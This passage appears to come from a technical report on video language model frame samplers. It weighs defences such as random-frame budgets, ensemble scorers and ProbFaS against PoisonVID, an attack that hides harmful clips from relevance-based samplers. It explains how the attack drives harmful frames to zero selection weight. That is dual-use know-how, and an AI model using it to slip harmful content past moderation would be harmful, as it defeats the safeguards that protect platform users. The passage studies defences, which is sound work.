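A compromise is to keep relevance scores for most of the budget and give the rest to random instants. Take the 136-second video with a four-second harmful clip and a budget of 32 frames. Suppose that 8 frames go to random instants, one in each 17-second segment. If the clip lies within one segment, the chance of catching it is 4/17, or 24%. If it lies half in one segment and half in the next, the chance is 1 − (15/17)², or 22%. That leaves 24 frames for relevance. Other splits work out as follows:

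| Random frames | Frames left for relevance | Chance that a random frame shows the clip |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 24 | 22% to 24% |
| 16 | 16 | 42% to 47% |
| 24 | 8 | 58% to 71% |
| 32 | 0 | 72% to 94% |

Nobody seems to have measured how reserving 8 of 32 frames for random picks affects accuracy, but results from KFS-Bench suggest a loss of about 1.2 percentage points. Li and colleagues marked the scenes needed to answer 888 Video-MME questions and built selections with a chosen share of relevant frames, filling the remaining places evenly from the rest of the video. When every needed scene was represented, InternVL3-8B answered 71.2% of questions correctly with 80% relevant frames and 70.0% with 60%. If a sampler's picks are 80% relevant, replacing a quarter of them with irrelevant frames produces the same drop from 80% to 60%. The loss would be smaller if some of the random frames turned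 out to be useful.

AKS's results suggest a similar figure. With LLaVA-Video-7B, cutting the frame budget from 32 to 16 without replacing the missing frames lowered accuracy by 0.3 points on LongVideoBench and 2.4 points on Video-MME.

The protection is small too. In Cao and colleagues' budget test, AKS kept an average of 0.58 altered harmful frames out of 32. If this number scales with the budget, 24 AKS frames would include 0.43 harmful frames and eight random frames would add 0.24, for a total of 0.67, barely more than the original 0.58. For an unaltered clip, the same calculation gives a drop from 1.69 harmful frames to about 1.5. Adding eight random frames to the existing 32 would avoid that loss but use 25% more visual tokens.

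Some samplers mix relevance and chance more gradually. BOLT draws frames with probabilities that depend on their scores, and *RIDGE* (2026) notes that low-scoring frames keep some chance of selection. An attacker can make that chance very small, though. In the version that Li and colleagues describe, a frame's weight is

((r − r_min) / (r_max − r_min))^α

where r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest scores in the video. The lowest-scoring frame gets a weight of zero, and PoisonVID pushes harmful frames towards exactly that position.

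Li and colleagues' sampler, ASCS, blends this rule with their clustering method, which ignores the question. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 32 frames, the blend scored 63.1% on Video-MME and 63.6% on LongVideoBench, better than either method alone. A mixed budget can therefore raise accuracy when the frames selected without using the question are well chosen, although Li and colleagues tuned the blend separately for each model and benchmark. ASCS relies more on clustering when the relevance scores have no clear peak, so an attack that removes the peak might make it depend less on the question. This would be useful to test.

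### Counting the computation

For the 136-second video, one scorer processes 136 candidates and an ensemble of three processes 408. FRAG scores 256 frames with a full VideoLLM, however long the video is. Uniform and random sampling need no scoring.

Zhang and colleagues' timings on a GH200, a data-centre processor, give a rough idea of what this means in seconds. Qwen3-VL-8B took 2.0 seconds to answer from 32 frames and 6.5 seconds from 128. The other times in this table combine those figures with their selection times for short videos:

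| Method | Scoring passes | Approximate total time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 32 frames | 0 | 2 s | Measured |
| One BLIP-2 scorer, 32 frames kept | 136 | 3 s | Scaled from shorter videos |
| Three scorers of similar size | 408 | 5 s | Estimate |
| Uniform, 128 frames | 0 | 6.5 s | Measured |
| Four random samples of 32 frames | 0 | 8 s | Four times one answer |
| FRAG, 32 frames kept | 256, with a VideoLLM | 15 s | Measured on shorter videos |

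The scorer times are for a platform that asks several questions about each video and encodes its frames only once. Scoring would take longer with a single question.

Four separate runs are slower than one run with all 128 frames, because the part of the work that grows with the square of the token count doesn't dominate at this size. Repeated sampling is therefore mainly useful for models that can't accept 128 frames at once.

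For videos averaging 40 minutes, one BLIP-2 scorer took 19.5 seconds, so three such scorers would take about a minute. FRAG took 12.5 seconds, but only because it uses 256 frames spaced more than nine seconds apart. Over half of all four-second clips would fall entirely between those frames.

A platform could offset the extra computation of an ensemble by scoring fewer candidate frames. Tang and colleagues found that scoring one frame every four seconds instead of every second lowered AKS's accuracy by 2.1 points on LongVideoBench at 32 frames and raised it by 0.5 on Video-MME. At one frame every three seconds, three scorers would need the same number of passes as one scorer at one frame per second, and a four-second clip would still contribute at least one candidate. Sampling one frame every ten seconds would miss 60% of such clips.

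Published timings vary a lot with the software. AKS took an average of 49.5 seconds per question in Zhang and colleagues' tests, although scoring candidates at the same rate with BLIP-2 took 8 seconds. They measured 47.6 seconds for QCA, while *QCA* reports about 1.2 seconds for matching 1,024 frames, probably because the two measurements include different steps. A platform that gave 128 uniform frames to Qwen3-VL-8B, instead of 32 selected with AKS's released code, would get more accurate answers on all three benchmarks about eight times faster.

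The effect of ensemble scoring on benchmark accuracy is unknown, but results from ProbFaS suggest a second scorer could help. ProbFaS prompts the answering model to rate whether each of 64 frames is useful, then uses the answers to correct BLIP-2's scores for the whole video. This added 0.9 points on Video-MME, 4.6 on MLVU and 4.0 on LongVideoBench, and took about 3.5 seconds per question. Half of the 64 frames are evenly spaced regardless of score, so in a 136-second video one of them would usually fall within a four-second clip. The answering model might then detect a fight that BLIP-2 had scored near zero, but nobody has tested ProbFaS against PoisonVID.

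### Robustness and accuracy for the same sampler

No study appears to report both robustness and benchmark accuracy for the same defended sampler. Cao and colleagues' comparison of defences reports only attack success rates, and the papers on frame selection test only ordinary videos. The clean accuracy of purifiers such as VideoPure was measured on action classifiers that received every frame.

For undefended samplers, it is possible to put the two halves together. Cao and colleagues and Tang and colleagues both tested LLaVA-Video-7B with 32 frames:

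| Sampler | LongVideoBench accuracy | Video-MME accuracy | PoisonVID success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AKS | 61.9% | 64.6% | 92% |
| Uniform | 57.9% | 63.9% | 97% |

At this budget, returning to uniform sampling lowers accuracy and makes the attack slightly more successful. Repeating the same two tests with an ensemble version of AKS and with a mixed budget would show whether either does better.
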